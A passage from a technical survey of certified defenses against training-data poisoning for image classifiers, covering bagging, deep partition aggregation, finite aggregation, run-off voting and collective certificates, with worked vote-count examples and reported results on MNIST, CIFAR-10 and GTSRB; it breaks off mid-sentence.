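Jia and colleagues prove that no method can certify a larger radius from *p*₁ and *p*₂ alone, without assumptions about the base learner. Their proof constructs the worst base learner that the Neyman-Pearson argument allows. It votes for the winner whenever its subsample contains a sample the attacker will remove, and for the runner-up whenever its subsample contains an inserted one. The remaining votes are assigned to the shared subsamples so that the totals match *p*₁ and *p*₂.

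A defender can certify more only with information beyond the two probabilities, such as how the models that share a particular sample vote. Rose and Oprea note that their own proof of tightness requires all the samples, including the altered ones, to be distinct. If the training set contains duplicates, the certificate is still valid, but their proof no longer shows that it is the best possible.

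The certified radius can also be larger if the attacker can make only small changes to each image. Plain bagging counts an image with one changed pixel the same as a completely new image. Rose and Oprea add random noise to the images in each subsample, which can hide small changes. On MNIST, this gives a substantially larger radius against an attacker who can move each image by a Euclidean distance of at most 1, equivalent to turning one pixel from black to white. At a distance of 2, equivalent to four such pixels, the radius is nearly the same as for unlimited changes. The noise also lowers accuracy on clean data, so it is worth using only against quite subtle attacks.

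### Estimating the probabilities

So far we have assumed that the gap is known exactly. In practice the defender estimates it by training perhaps 1,000 models and counting their votes, say 640 for "cat" and 220 for "dog". The true probability of a vote for "cat" might be lower than 64%, and the certificate has to allow for that.

Jia and colleagues use Clopper-Pearson bounds, a standard way to estimate a probability from a count. The lower bound for cat is the probability at which 640 or more votes out of 1,000 would be very rare. The upper bound for dog is the probability at which 220 or fewer would be equally rare. The certificate then replaces *p*₁ with the lower bound and *p*₂ with the upper bound. If the bounds overlap, the algorithm abstains, and the image does not count as certified.

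Jia and colleagues allow a total error probability of 0.001 for the whole test set. They divide it equally among the 10,000 test images, and again among the 10 classes, which leaves one in 100 million for each bound. At that level, 640 votes for cat give a lower bound of only about 55.2% on its probability, and 220 votes for dog give an upper bound of almost 30%. The gap between the two classes shrinks from 0.42 in the vote shares to about 0.25 in the bounds.

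The radius falls accordingly, to 6 alterations, 14 removals or 11 insertions. Levine and Feizi's 50 disjoint partitions certify 5 alterations, 10 removals or 10 insertions with a twentieth as many models, because their method counts the votes of the entire ensemble without estimation. Training 10,000 models would recover most of the loss, raising the radius to 10 alterations or 15 insertions. Jia and colleagues likewise found that more models raise the certified fraction, while the permitted error probability has relatively little effect.

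Even if all 1,000 models agree, the bounds still allow a small probability for some other class, which limits the certified radius. With 50,000 training samples, the largest possible radius is 32 alterations for subsamples of size *m* = 1,000, 65 for *m* = 500 and 327 for *m* = 100. Smaller subsamples therefore allow much larger radii, provided the base models can still learn from them.

The confidence bounds also assume that the defender draws the subsamples independently of the data. An attacker who knew the random seed in advance could poison the samples that appear in the most subsamples, and the error probability would no longer hold. Deep partition aggregation does not need this assumption, since its proof covers an attacker who knows the hash.

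### Errors that accumulate

An error probability of 0.001 means that, with probability at least 99.9%, every certificate issued for the test set is valid. It doesn't mean that one certificate in a thousand is wrong.

This guarantee covers a fixed number of inputs. Wang and colleagues object that a deployed model keeps receiving new ones, so the total error probability continues to grow. A defender who allows an error probability of 0.001 for every 10,000 inputs can be only 90% confident that every certificate issued for the first million is valid.

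The problem is mild when the number of inputs is large but known. Dividing the same 0.001 among a million inputs from the start would widen the bounds in the cat example by only about an eighth. If a service has no planned end, the defender would have to keep lowering the error allowance, and later inputs would get smaller radii for the same votes. Certificates from disjoint partitions avoid this problem because they have no error probability to divide.

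### Results on digits and photographs

On MNIST, with *m* = 100 and 1,000 models, Jia and colleagues certified 91.1% of the test images against 100 poisoned samples. About 15% of the subsamples would contain poison, so for each certified image the top label had to lead the runner-up by at least 30.8 percentage points after allowing for estimation error. The base models achieved this with an average of ten training examples per digit class.

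Jia and colleagues also compared bagging with two earlier approaches on the easier task of telling ones from sevens. With *m* = 50, bagging certified 96.95% of the test images against 50 poisoned samples. Differentially private training and an extension of Rosenfeld and colleagues' random flipping, both tuned to similar clean accuracy, certified none.

The result for random flipping is weak evidence of how well it performs on the task it was designed for. Its certificate counts changed values, and an MNIST image with its label has 785 values. Covering 50 arbitrary samples would therefore require a certificate for 39,250 changed values, while covering 50 flipped labels would require one for only 50.

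CIFAR-10 is harder because a network learns much less about photographs from a few hundred examples. Jia and colleagues used *m* = 500 by default. They then tried transfer learning, using Inception-v3, a classifier pretrained on ImageNet, to turn each photograph into a list of features. The base models learned only to classify those features. This allowed them to reduce *m* to 100 and significantly increased the certified fraction. The smaller subsamples alone raise the maximum possible radius fivefold, as the figures for a unanimous vote show.

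The certificate doesn't cover the pretrained network. Jia and colleagues assume nobody has poisoned it, since a corrupted feature extractor would affect every base model.

### Random or disjoint subsets

In 2022, Wang and colleagues compared the published CIFAR-10 results and concluded that disjoint partitions typically work better than random selection. The random selection results include those for bagging and those from *A Framework of Randomized Selection Based Certified Defenses Against Data Poisoning Attacks*.

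| Poisoned samples | Certified fraction, disjoint partitions | Certified fraction, random selection |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | over 46% | under 40% |
| 20 | about 34% | under 25% |

The methods might rank differently against an attacker who alters samples. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the papers on random selection allow a somewhat more general attacker, but they consider insertions the most practical threat, and all the methods cover insertions. Altering ten samples produces a symmetric difference of 20, for which disjoint partitions certify about 34%. Random selection's figure for ten poisoned samples could be higher or lower.

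On MNIST, bagging does better than partitioning against alterations. It certifies 91.1% of the digits against 100 alterations. Wang and colleagues report that 1,200 disjoint partitions certify 92.1% at a symmetric difference of 100, but 100 alterations require a symmetric difference of 200, at which the partitions certify 86.5%.

The base learners also differed. Jia and colleagues used example networks from a software library, while Levine and Feizi used another architecture with its own training recipe. Part of the difference on CIFAR-10 may therefore come from better base models rather than from how the defenders divided the data.

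Bagging can take much more computation than partitioning. Fifty partitions of CIFAR-10 together contain each image once, while a thousand subsamples of 500 images contain half a million images, or ten times as much training data per pass. Rose and Oprea, who still used plain bagging as a baseline in 2026, trained 10,000 models for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10, and list the computation required among the limitations of their method. Hash bagging, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses a hash to choose the subsets instead of drawing them independently at random.

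## Finite aggregation: overlapping subsets

In deep partition aggregation, each poisoned sample reaches one base model, and the defender has to allow for that model switching its vote from the winner to the runner-up. Finite aggregation, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses each sample to train several models, so the defender can check how those models vote. Some of them usually vote for the runner-up already, and an attacker gains nothing by controlling them. Like deep partition aggregation, the method uses a fixed set of models and counts their votes exactly.

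### Splitting and spreading

The defender chooses *k*, which has the same role as before, and a spreading degree *d*, the number of base models that use each sample. The method then has four steps:

1. Split the training set into *kd* small buckets. The hash is the same as before, with *kd* in place of *k*.
2. Copy each bucket into *d* of *kd* training subsets.
3. Train one base model on each subset.
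4. Return the class with the most votes, breaking ties by class number.

Each subset contains *d* buckets, or about 1/*k* of the data, as a partition does. For CIFAR-10 with *k* = 50 and *d* = 20, each of the 1,000 buckets holds about 50 images, and each of the 1,000 models trains on 20 buckets, or about 1,000 images. With *d* = 1, the method is the same as deep partition aggregation.

Wang and colleagues spread the buckets across subsets using *d* different offsets, drawn at random once with a fixed seed. Bucket *j* goes to the subsets numbered *j* plus each offset, wrapping around to 0 after the last subset. This rule depends only on the bucket's number, so a poisoned sample cannot change where other samples go.

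The smallest interesting case is *k* = 3 and *d* = 3, with nine buckets and nine models. Suppose the offsets are 0, 1 and 2, and the models vote on a photograph of a cat. Model 0 votes "dog", model 3 "frog", model 6 "deer", and the other six "cat".

| Bucket | Models trained on it | Their votes | Most that one poisoned sample can take from cat's lead over dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 1, 2 | dog, cat, cat | 0 + 2 + 2 = 4 |
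| 1 | 1, 2, 3 | cat, cat, frog | 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 |
| 2 | 2, 3, 4 | cat, frog, cat | 5 |
| 3 | 3, 4, 5 | frog, cat, cat | 5 |
| 4 | 4, 5, 6 | cat, cat, deer | 5 |
| 5 | 5, 6, 7 | cat, deer, cat | 5 |
| 6 | 6, 7, 8 | deer, cat, cat | 5 |
| 7 | 7, 8, 0 | cat, cat, dog | 4 |
| 8 | 8, 0, 1 | cat, dog, cat | 4 |

Cat leads dog by six votes to one. A poisoned sample in bucket 1 could change three votes to dog, making the count 4 to 4, and cat wins that tie. No other class can overtake cat with one poisoned sample either, so the certified radius is 1. If three disjoint partitions had voted two to one for cat, the same proportion, one switched vote would have changed the prediction.

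The gain depends on how the models' training sets overlap. With offsets 0, 3 and 6, models 0, 3 and 6 would all train on the same three buckets, as would models 1, 4 and 7, and models 2, 5 and 8. The defender would then have only three different training sets, each used three times.

### The theorem

Let *p*(*c*) be the share of all *kd* votes that go to class *c*, and let *p*ⱼ(*c*) be its share among the *d* models that use bucket *j*. If *c* is the winner and *c*′ a rival, the weight of bucket *j* is

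*w*ⱼ = 1 + *p*ⱼ(*c*) − *p*ⱼ(*c*′).

The theorem guarantees the prediction against *s* insertions and removals if, for every rival *c*′,

(1/*k*) × (the sum of the *s* largest weights) ≤ *p*(*c*) − *p*(*c*′) − **1**(*c*′ < *c*)/(*kd*).

The right-hand side is the winner's lead, less one vote if the rival would win a tie. The left-hand side is an upper bound on how much *s* poisoned samples can reduce that lead. The factor 1/*k* is the share of models that one sample can affect, and the weight depends on how those models currently vote. The weight is 2 if they all vote for the winner, 1 if they all vote for classes other than the winner and the rival, and 0 if they all vote for the rival.

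The proof is the same as for disjoint partitions, except that a poisoned sample now changes the training data of *d* models. If all *d* vote for the rival, each one that used to vote for the winner reduces the lead by two votes, and each one that voted for a third class reduces it by one. *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) calls the total reduction for a bucket its poisoning power. Together, *s* poisoned samples can reduce the lead by at most the sum of their buckets' poisoning powers. A second sample in the same bucket adds nothing, so the worst case is one sample in each of the *s* buckets with the most poisoning power.

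No weight exceeds 2, the value that the theorem for disjoint partitions assumes for every poisoned sample, so the new radius is never smaller for a given set of votes. However, the defender has to check every rival class, because the runner-up may not be the easiest to promote, as *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ₀ Adversarial Attacks* (2023) points out. A class with slightly fewer votes overall may gain more from the poisoning of certain buckets if few of the models that use those buckets already vote for it.

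### From a radius of 10 to 14, or to 11

In the fifty-vote example, cat led dog by 64% to 22%, a gap of 0.42. With disjoint partitions, each poisoned sample can reduce the gap by 2/50 = 0.04, so the radius is 10. With overlapping subsets, if the models using each bucket vote in the same proportions as the whole ensemble, every weight is 1.42. Each poisoned sample can then reduce the gap by at most 1.42/50 = 0.0284, and the radius rises to 14.

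Poisoning some buckets changes more votes than poisoning others, and the theorem has to assume that the attacker picks the worst ones. For example, if *d* = 20 and 640 of the 1,000 models vote "cat" while 220 vote "dog", the lead is 420 votes. The 20 models that use an average bucket cast 12.8 votes for "cat" and 4.4 for "dog", so poisoning it removes up to 28.4 votes from the lead. Some buckets have 18 models voting "cat" and only one voting "dog", and poisoning one of those removes up to 37.

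If the votes are spread over the buckets at random, the eleven worst buckets together typically account for about 408 votes, just under the lead of 420. A twelfth adds about 36, so the radius is 11. As *d* grows, the proportions within each bucket slowly approach the overall ones. On the same assumption, a radius of 14 would require a *d* above 1,000, which would give CIFAR-10 more buckets than images.

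Wang and colleagues compared the two certificates on the same set of trained CIFAR-10 models. With *k* = 50 and *d* = 32, the new certificate gave a larger radius for 37.92% of the test images, by an average of 1.18. With *d* = 5, the radius increased for only 1.49% of the images. More partitions leave more room for improvement. With *k* = 250 and *d* = 16, the radius increased for half the images, by an average of 3.21.

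### Models that several poisoned samples reach

The theorem gives a lower bound on the true radius, because it can count the same vote twice. In the nine-model example, the weights of buckets 0 and 1 are worth 4 and 5 votes, 9 in total. But models 1 and 2 train on both buckets, so poisoning both affects only models 0 to 3 and can reduce the lead by at most 5 votes.

Finding the attacker's best choice of buckets without double counting is computationally hard. *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ₀ Adversarial Attacks* notes that certification with overlapping subsets is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every large case efficiently. Wang and colleagues' theorem avoids this problem because it only requires sorting the weights and adding up the largest.

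An optimisation program can compute a tighter bound when the ensemble is small enough. Ooi's *Improved Ensemble-Based Certified Defenses Against Data Poisoning* describes one that counts each affected model once. With *k* = 50 and *d* = 16, the program required so much computation at 20 poisoned samples that Ooi evaluated only 100 CIFAR-10 images.

*Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks* (2022) extends overlapping subsets to models that predict a number, such as a house price. The ensemble returns the median of its models' predictions, and the certificate guarantees that the median stays below a chosen threshold. Each prediction counts as a vote for "below" or "above" the threshold, so the defender can reuse a certificate for two-class classification.

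### Infinite aggregation

As *d* grows, so does the number of subsets, but each sample still reaches a fraction 1/*k* of them. If samples are spread randomly, the limit is binomial selection with probability 1/*k*, which Wang and colleagues call infinite aggregation. Deep partition aggregation (*d* = 1) and binomial selection (infinite *d*) are therefore the two ends of one family.

In the limit of infinitely many models, a counterpart of the theorem gives a weight to each sample instead of each bucket. For a sample already in the training set, the weight is 1 plus the gap between winner and rival among the models that use it. This gap can still differ from the gap across all models. For example, a clear photograph of a cat may make the models trained on it more likely to predict "cat", in which case removing it would do more damage than removing an average image.

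A newly inserted sample has a weight of 1 plus the overall gap, because the rest of its subset is a random selection of the clean data. If an attacker can only insert samples, the radius is therefore 14, as in the ideal case of the cat example.

Jia and colleagues' certificate for bagging uses only the overall vote shares, yet its radius for insertions in the same example was 17. The difference arises because adding up the weights double-counts subsets that contain several inserted samples. The 17 samples reach only about 29% of the subsets, but adding their weights gives 17/50, or 34%. Knowing how the models vote on each sample's subsets therefore doesn't guarantee a larger radius than bagging's.

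The stronger argument for finite aggregation is that it needs no estimation. With 1,000 models, sampling error reduced bagging's radius in the example to 11 insertions. Finite aggregation with 1,000 models also certifies 11 changes, in any mixture of insertions and removals, and its certificate has no probability of error.

### Gains in the certified fraction

Wang and colleagues used the same networks and training settings as Levine and Feizi. The table shows the attack size with the largest gain for each setting.

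| Dataset | *k* | *d* | Insertions and removals | Certified fraction, disjoint | Certified fraction, overlapping | Gain in percentage points | Clean accuracy, disjoint and overlapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 32 | 300 | 77.12% | 80.17% | 3.05 | 95.75%, 95.94% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 32 | 10 | 46.44% | 50.31% | 3.87 | 70.15%, 70.44% |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 16 | 20 | 34.01% | 37.56% | 3.55 | 55.84%, 55.90% |
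| GTSRB | 100 | 32 | 15 | 30.19% | 34.96% | 4.77 | 55.56%, 55.35% |

Clean accuracy hardly changes, because each base model still trains on about 1/*k* of the data. On CIFAR-10 with *k* = 50, the base models averaged 56.15% accuracy with disjoint partitions and 56.27% with overlapping subsets. Unlike with a larger *k*, the main drawback of a larger *d* is the extra computation.

Ooi's later experiments gave similar results. On CIFAR-10 with *k* = 50, *d* = 16 and ten poisoned samples, overlapping subsets certified 48.16% of the test images and disjoint partitions 46.30%. Wang and colleagues had reported 48.85% and 46.44%.

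Small values of *d* improve the results little. With *d* = 5 and *k* = 50, the gain on CIFAR-10 was at most one percentage point at the attack sizes Wang and colleagues list. In a few settings the certified fraction fell slightly, for example by 0.81 points on GTSRB with *k* = 50, *d* = 8 and 15 poisoned samples. This does not contradict the theorem, because the theorem guarantees a radius at least as large only for the same set of votes, and changing *d* means training different models.

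### Large attacks and the cost of training

On CIFAR-10 with *k* = 50 and *d* = 32, the gain was 3.87 percentage points at 10 poisoned samples, 2.57 at 15 and 0.57 at 20. Certifying an image against 20 poisoned samples under the disjoint rule requires a gap of about 0.8 between the vote shares of the top two classes. At that gap, so few models vote for other classes that the average weight is already about 1.8. Even if every bucket's models voted in the same proportions as the ensemble, the radius would rise only from 20 to 22, and if the vote were unanimous, it would not rise at all.

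Rezaei and colleagues found that finite aggregation can certify fewer images than disjoint partitions when the attack is large. Double counting may contribute, because as the number of poisoned samples grows, more models are trained on several of them. *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ₀ Adversarial Attacks* suggests this explanation for a similar decline in its own experiments, in which each model received a subset of the pixels instead of the images.

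Ties cause one exception to the pattern. On GTSRB with *k* = 50 and 24 poisoned samples, close to the maximum possible radius, the certified fraction rose from 14.27% to 17.61% with *d* = 32. Wang and colleagues attribute the extra improvement to the smaller tie term. One vote is 2% of the total with 50 models, but less than 0.1% with 1,600.

Training takes about *d* times as long as with disjoint partitions, because there are *d* times as many models and each is trained on the same amount of data. For CIFAR-10 with *k* = 250, Rezaei and colleagues report about 3 hours on one GPU for disjoint partitions and 47.3 hours for finite aggregation with *d* = 16. The defender also has to store all the models and run them all for each prediction, which *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* describes as a drawback of voting defenses in general. The MNIST result in the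 table required 38,400 models, compared with 1,200 for disjoint partitions.

Finite aggregation requires a lot of extra training for a gain of three to five percentage points, and changing how the models vote can achieve more with far less training. On CIFAR-10 with *k* = 50, Rezaei and colleagues' two-round vote over disjoint partitions certified more images than finite aggregation with *d* = 32 at attack sizes of 15 and above, using one thirty-second of the training compute.

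## Run-off election: a two-round vote

Seven of the fifty models in the cat example voted for neither cat nor dog, and a plain vote makes no use of them. In 2023, Rezaei and colleagues introduced run-off election, which uses such models by adding a second round in which every model chooses between the two leading classes. The defender trains the same models on the same partitions as in deep partition aggregation and changes only how the votes are counted.

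### The voting rule

A neural network computes a score, called a logit, for every class and votes for the class with the highest score. Plain voting discards the other scores. A model that votes "frog" may give "cat" a much higher score than "dog", which is useful when cat and dog are the two leading classes.

The run-off has two rounds:

1. Each base model votes for its highest-scoring class. The two classes with the most votes become the finalists.
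2. Each base model votes for the finalist to which it gives the higher score. The finalist with more votes wins.

Both rounds use the same tie-breaking rule as plain voting.

The second round counts how many models prefer each class instead of adding up their scores. If it added scores, an attacker who controlled one model could give "dog" a score so large that the other 49 models no longer mattered. With counting, a corrupted model still has only one vote per round.

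With only two classes, both rounds give the same result as a plain vote, so the run-off doesn't improve certificates for tasks such as spam filtering. It doesn't improve certificates for regression either, because they reduce to a two-class vote. *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ₀ Adversarial Attacks* therefore reports only plain voting in its experiments on temperatures and house prices.

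### The attacker's three routes

Suppose that cat wins the run-off and dog is the other finalist. An attacker can change the prediction in three ways:

- Dog overtakes cat in the second round.
- Another class, say frog, overtakes dog in the first round and then beats cat in the second. This can be the easiest route if dog is only just ahead of frog and many models score frog above cat.
- Two classes overtake cat in the first round, so that cat never reaches the second.

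The certificate puts a lower bound on the number of poisoned samples each route requires. The certified radius is the smallest of these bounds minus one.

### One against one

Let *n*(*a*) be the number of first-round votes for class *a*, and let *n*(*a*, *b*) be the number of models that score *a* above *b*. The lead of *a* over *b* in each round, adjusted for ties, is

*G*₁(*a*, *b*) = *n*(*a*) − *n*(*b*) − **1**(*b* < *a*),

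*G*₂(*a*, *b*) = *n*(*a*, *b*) − *n*(*b*, *a*) − **1**(*b* < *a*).

Class *a* is ahead of *b* as long as the lead is zero or more. With disjoint partitions, a poisoned sample affects one model and can shrink either lead by at most two. For *b* to overtake *a* in round *i*, the attacker therefore needs at least

*C*ᵢ(*a*, *b*) = ⌊*G*ᵢ(*a*, *b*)/2⌋ + 1

poisoned samples, or none if *b* is already ahead. This is the one-against-one certificate. Applied to the first round alone, it gives the same radius as deep partition aggregation.

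Let *w* be the winner and *s* the other finalist. Winning the second round with *s* takes at least *C*₂(*w*, *s*) samples. A replacement *c* has to overtake *s* in the first round and *w* in the second, which takes at least

max [ *C*₁(*s*, *c*), *C*₂(*w*, *c*) ]

samples. The formula takes the larger number instead of the sum because one corrupted model can help with both tasks. If a model voted for dog and scored cat above frog, switching it to frog reduces dog's lead in the first round and cat's lead in the second.

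### Two against one

Removing the winner in the first round is harder because two classes have to overtake it. Each model that switches from cat to dog reduces cat's lead over dog by two, but its lead over frog by only one. The attacker has to divide the switches between the two rivals.

Rezaei and colleagues solve this with a dynamic programme, a procedure that builds the answer for large leads from the answers for smaller ones. Let *g* and *h* be the winner's first-round leads over the two rivals, and let *D*(*g*, *h*) be the smallest number of switches that makes both leads negative. If both are negative already, *D*(*g*, *h*) = 0. Otherwise,

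*D*(*g*, *h*) = 1 + min [ *D*(*g* − 2, *h* − 1), *D*(*g* − 1, *h* − 2) ].

The two terms in the minimum correspond to giving the next vote to one rival or the other. This version of the recurrence follows *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ₀ Adversarial Attacks*, which changed the original stopping rule slightly to make the count exact.

For disjoint partitions, the recurrence also has a closed-form solution. When both leads are zero or more, *D*(*g*, *h*) is the largest of (*g* + 1)/2, (*h* + 1)/2 and (*g* + *h* + 2)/3, rounded up. The last term is usually the largest when the leads are similar. It follows from the sum of the leads, which must fall by at least *g* + *h* + 2 and falls by three with each switch.

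The two-against-one certificate is the smallest value of *D* over all pairs of rivals. There are 36 pairs with ten classes and 861 with the 43 classes of GTSRB. Because *D* depends only on the leads, the defender can compute a table of its values once and use it for every image.

Combining the routes, the certified radius is

*r* = min { *C*₂(*w*, *s*), minₓ max [ *C*₁(*s*, *x*), *C*₂(*w*, *x*) ], min *D* } − 1,

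where *x* runs over the classes other than *w* and *s*.

### Recounting the fifty votes

In the fifty-vote example, cat has 32 first-round votes, dog 11 and frog 3, so cat and dog are the finalists. Suppose five of the seven models that voted for other classes score cat above dog, and the other two score dog above cat. Cat then wins the second round by 37 to 13.

After 12 switches the count is 25 to 25, and cat wins the tie. A thirteenth switch makes dog the winner. If neither of the other routes takes fewer than 13 samples, the radius is 12, compared with 10 under plain voting.

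| Route | Count before the attack | Poisoned samples required |
|---|---|---|
| Dog wins the second round | Cat 37, dog 13 | 13 |
| Another class replaces dog and beats cat | Cat at least 40, other class at most 10 | At least 15 |
| Dog and frog both overtake cat in the first round | Cat 32, dog 11, frog 3 | 18 |

The second row assumes that cat would beat every other class by at least 40 to 10. Five samples are enough to put frog ahead of dog and into the second round, but frog needs 16 to beat cat there. Bird needs 15, because it wins ties against cat.

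For the third row, cat leads dog by 21 votes and frog by 29, so the formula gives 52/3, rounded up to 18. With 18 switches, the attacker can leave cat with 14 votes and give dog and frog 16 each. With 17, cat keeps 15 votes, and dog and frog would together need 18 more votes to reach 16 each. The attacker can't remove cat with fewer than 18 switches by using any other pair of classes.

The radius depends on how many of the seven models score cat above dog. If *a* of them do, cat gets 32 + *a* votes in the second round and dog gets 18 − *a*, so an attacker needs 8 + *a* poisoned samples to make dog win. The radius is therefore 7 + *a*. It exceeds the plain radius of 10 when at least four of the seven score cat higher, and reaches 14 when all of them do. If all seven score dog higher, it drops to 7.

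The run-off can certify less than a plain vote on the same models, whereas finite aggregation's theorem never gives a smaller radius for a given set of votes. The run-off can also change the prediction. If cat leads dog by 20 to 18 in the first round and nine of the other twelve models prefer dog to cat, dog wins the second round by 27 to 23.

### Close three-way races

A large majority in the second round doesn't help if the winner barely reaches that round. Suppose 18 models vote "cat", 16 "dog" and 16 "frog", and every model that votes for dog or frog ranks cat second. Cat beats either of them by 34 to 16 in the second round, which would be enough to withstand nine poisoned samples if cat were certain to reach it.

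The certified radius is only 1, because switching one cat vote to dog and another to frog leaves cat with 16 votes and its rivals with 17 each, which eliminates cat in the first round. A plain vote also certifies a radius of 1 here. The run-off therefore helps most when one class has a clear first-round lead and most of the models that voted for neither finalist prefer it to the runner-up.

### An older problem in election theory

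Base models resemble voters in an election because their scores rank all the classes. In research on elections, the margin of victory is the smallest number of changed ballots that can change the winner. *Decisive Margins in Differentially Private Voting* (2026) credits Xia with showing in 2012 how to compute this margin exactly for a plurality vote with a run-off. It also gives its own certificate for elections in which noise added to protect voters' privacy affects both rounds of the count.

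Rezaei and colleagues' certificate can be smaller than the exact margin would allow. Suppose cat has 26 first-round votes, dog 14 and frog 10. Every model that voted "dog" scores frog above cat, and every model that voted "frog" scores cat above dog. Cat beats dog by 36 to 14 in the second round, but would beat frog by only 26 to 24.

The attacker needs three samples for frog to overtake dog in the first round and two for frog to beat cat in the second. The certificate uses the larger number, three, so the certified radius is 2. The attack actually takes four samples, so the true radius is 3. The models that voted "dog" already rank frog above cat, so corrupting them doesn't help frog in the second round. The attacker has to corrupt at least two models that voted "cat", and each of those reduces dog's lead over frog by only one.

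The certificate misses this because it uses only the totals for each pair of classes, not which models they come from. A defender has the full rankings and could compute the exact value for disjoint partitions, but this would help only on images where the replacement route determines the radius.

### Measured gains and training time

Over disjoint partitions, Rezaei and colleagues' run-off certified roughly three to five percentage points more test images than plain voting at larger attack sizes, but sometimes slightly fewer at small ones. The cat example suggests why. When the vote on an image is narrow, the remaining models may well vote for the runner-up. An image that withstands a large attack usually has a dominant class, which most of the remaining models are likely to vote for too.

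These gains are about as large as those from finite aggregation, but the run-off needs no more models than plain voting, so it avoids finite aggregation's *d*-fold increase in training time. The run-off also adds almost no computation to a prediction, because each network computes all its class scores anyway.

Rezaei and colleagues also define a version of the run-off over overlapping subsets, which combines it with finite aggregation. This version requires as much training compute as finite aggregation, so the run-off no longer saves compute.

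*Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ₀ Adversarial Attacks* also tests the run-off in its own defense, which divides pixels instead of training images. The certificate covers an attacker who changes a limited number of pixel positions in any of the training images, in the test image, or in both. On MNIST, the run-off made a large difference when the defense used many weak models, but little when it used a few accurate ones.

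| Number of models | Clean accuracy, plain vote | Clean accuracy, run-off | Certified fraction at 12 pixels, plain vote | Certified fraction at 12 pixels, run-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 95.77% | 96.06% | 20.05% | 20.28% |
| 60 | 83.54% | 87.22% | 39.10% | 50.52% |
| 105 | 62.53% | 74.45% | 29.27% | 40.32% |
| 240 | 28.13% | 48.33% | 19.57% | 28.30% |

Weak models scatter their votes over many classes, which leaves more votes that the second round can recover. With 240 models on MNIST, each model receives only three or four of a digit's 784 pixels. On CIFAR-10, the certified fraction rose by at most 3.8 points, much closer to the improvement Rezaei and colleagues found. The MNIST figures may not carry over to ensembles that give each model different images instead of different pixels, because those models' mistakes have other causes.

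### Averaging several models per partition

In their abstract, Rezaei and colleagues also report much larger improvements, of around 12 to 27 percentage points over the previous best results. These come from combining the run-off with a boosted version of deep partition aggregation. For each partition, the defender trains several models with different random seeds and averages their scores to produce a single vote.

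The theorem for disjoint partitions applies unchanged. A poisoned sample may corrupt all the models trained on its partition, but together they have only one vote. In effect, the defender has chosen a base learner that needs more compute. Averaging can make it more accurate, because models that start from different random weights make partly different mistakes.

The 27-point gain comes from one configuration, CIFAR-10 with *k* = 50 and 32 models per partition. Nearly all of it is due to the averaging, since the boosted ensemble scores almost as well with a plain vote. This configuration also takes no less training than finite aggregation with *d* = 32, since both train 1,600 models on about 1,000 images each. The method's low training time comes from a different version.

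In that configuration, going from 16 to 32 models per partition raised the certified fraction by about ten points at an attack size of 10, but in the other settings that Rezaei and colleagues report, it added almost nothing. A small gain is expected if the random errors in the scores are independent, because averaging 16 models already removes 15/16 of their variance, or about 94%, and averaging 32 removes about 97%. That extra 3% probably does not explain a ten-point gain on one dataset with one value of *k*. Some other difference between the two training runs seems more likely, so the results with 16 models are a safer guide to what averaging can achieve.

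### Voting rules since 2023

The later paper *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* lists the run-off among the leading defenses against general poisoning, but certifies a plain majority vote. For a run-off, its method would need both the number of flipped labels that change each base model's vote and the number that reverse a model's preference between two classes when neither is its first choice.

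Changing what each model learns from can also widen the margin. *CARVY-FL* (Nakada, Nakamura and colleagues, 2026), a defense for models trained across many users' devices, keeps the plain vote but replaces random groups of users with groups that each contain a wide mix of data. The paper reports that the ensemble then tolerates nearly twice as many malicious users. Its experiments use an extreme case in which different kinds of users hold entirely different classes, so a random group can easily lack some classes. There is less to gain from regrouping when hashing already gives every partition a fair sample of the data, as it does for the standard image benchmarks.

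## Hash bagging: certifying many predictions at once

A certified fraction adds up pointwise certificates, so it assumes the attacker can choose a new set of poisoned samples, up to the full budget, for each test image. Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024) point out in *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* that a defender usually trains a model once and uses it for all predictions, so the attacker must use the same poisoned samples against every target.

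In 2022, Chen and colleagues published a collective certificate that takes this into account. It works for any form of bagging, including disjoint partitions. They found that ordinary bagging does badly under this certificate and proposed hash bagging as a replacement.

### Two photographs and one poisoned sample

Suppose five models, each trained on its own partition, vote on three photographs of cats, and the attacker can insert or remove one sample.

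| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo A | cat | cat | dog | frog | deer |
| Photo B | dog | frog | deer | cat | cat |
| Photo C | cat | dog | cat | frog | deer |

Cat wins on both photo A and photo B with two votes, against one for each rival. To change the prediction on photo A, the attacker has to corrupt model 1 or model 2, because changing any other vote at best produces a tie, which cat wins. To change the prediction on photo B, they have to corrupt model 4 or model 5. Both photos have a certified radius of zero, so the certified fraction at an attack size of one is 0%. Yet a single sample can change at most one of the two predictions.

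Wang and colleagues measured this gap on CIFAR-10 with 50 disjoint partitions. At an attack size of one, the certified fraction was 67.85%, while accuracy under the worst single attack was at least 68.79%. Clean accuracy was 70.15%, so 230 of the 10,000 test images were classified correctly but lacked a certificate, and a single poisoned sample could cause at most 136 of them to be misclassified. With finite aggregation at *d* = 32, the certified fraction and the bound on worst-case accuracy were closer, at 68.92% and 69.34%. On MNIST with 1,200 partitions, they were identical.

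When the attack size is one, a defender can find the worst attack by trying every partition. When it is ten, there are about 10 billion ways to choose ten partitions out of 50, so the defender needs a more efficient method than trying them all.

### The attacker's choice as an integer program

Chen and colleagues write the attacker's problem as an integer program, an optimisation problem whose variables must be whole numbers. For disjoint partitions, each base model *i* has one variable, *a*ᵢ, which is 1 if the attacker corrupts that model and 0 otherwise. The only constraint is that the variables add up to at most the attack size, *s*.

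The objective is the number of test images whose prediction changes. Let *c* be the original winner on an image and *c*′ a rival. As in finite aggregation, corrupting a model reduces the lead of *c* over *c*′ by two votes if the model voted for *c*, one if it voted for a third class, and none if it voted for *c*′. The prediction changes if, for at least one rival, the total reduction exceeds the lead, or equals it when the rival wins ties.

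For photo A and the rival dog, the lead is one vote and cat wins ties, so the condition is

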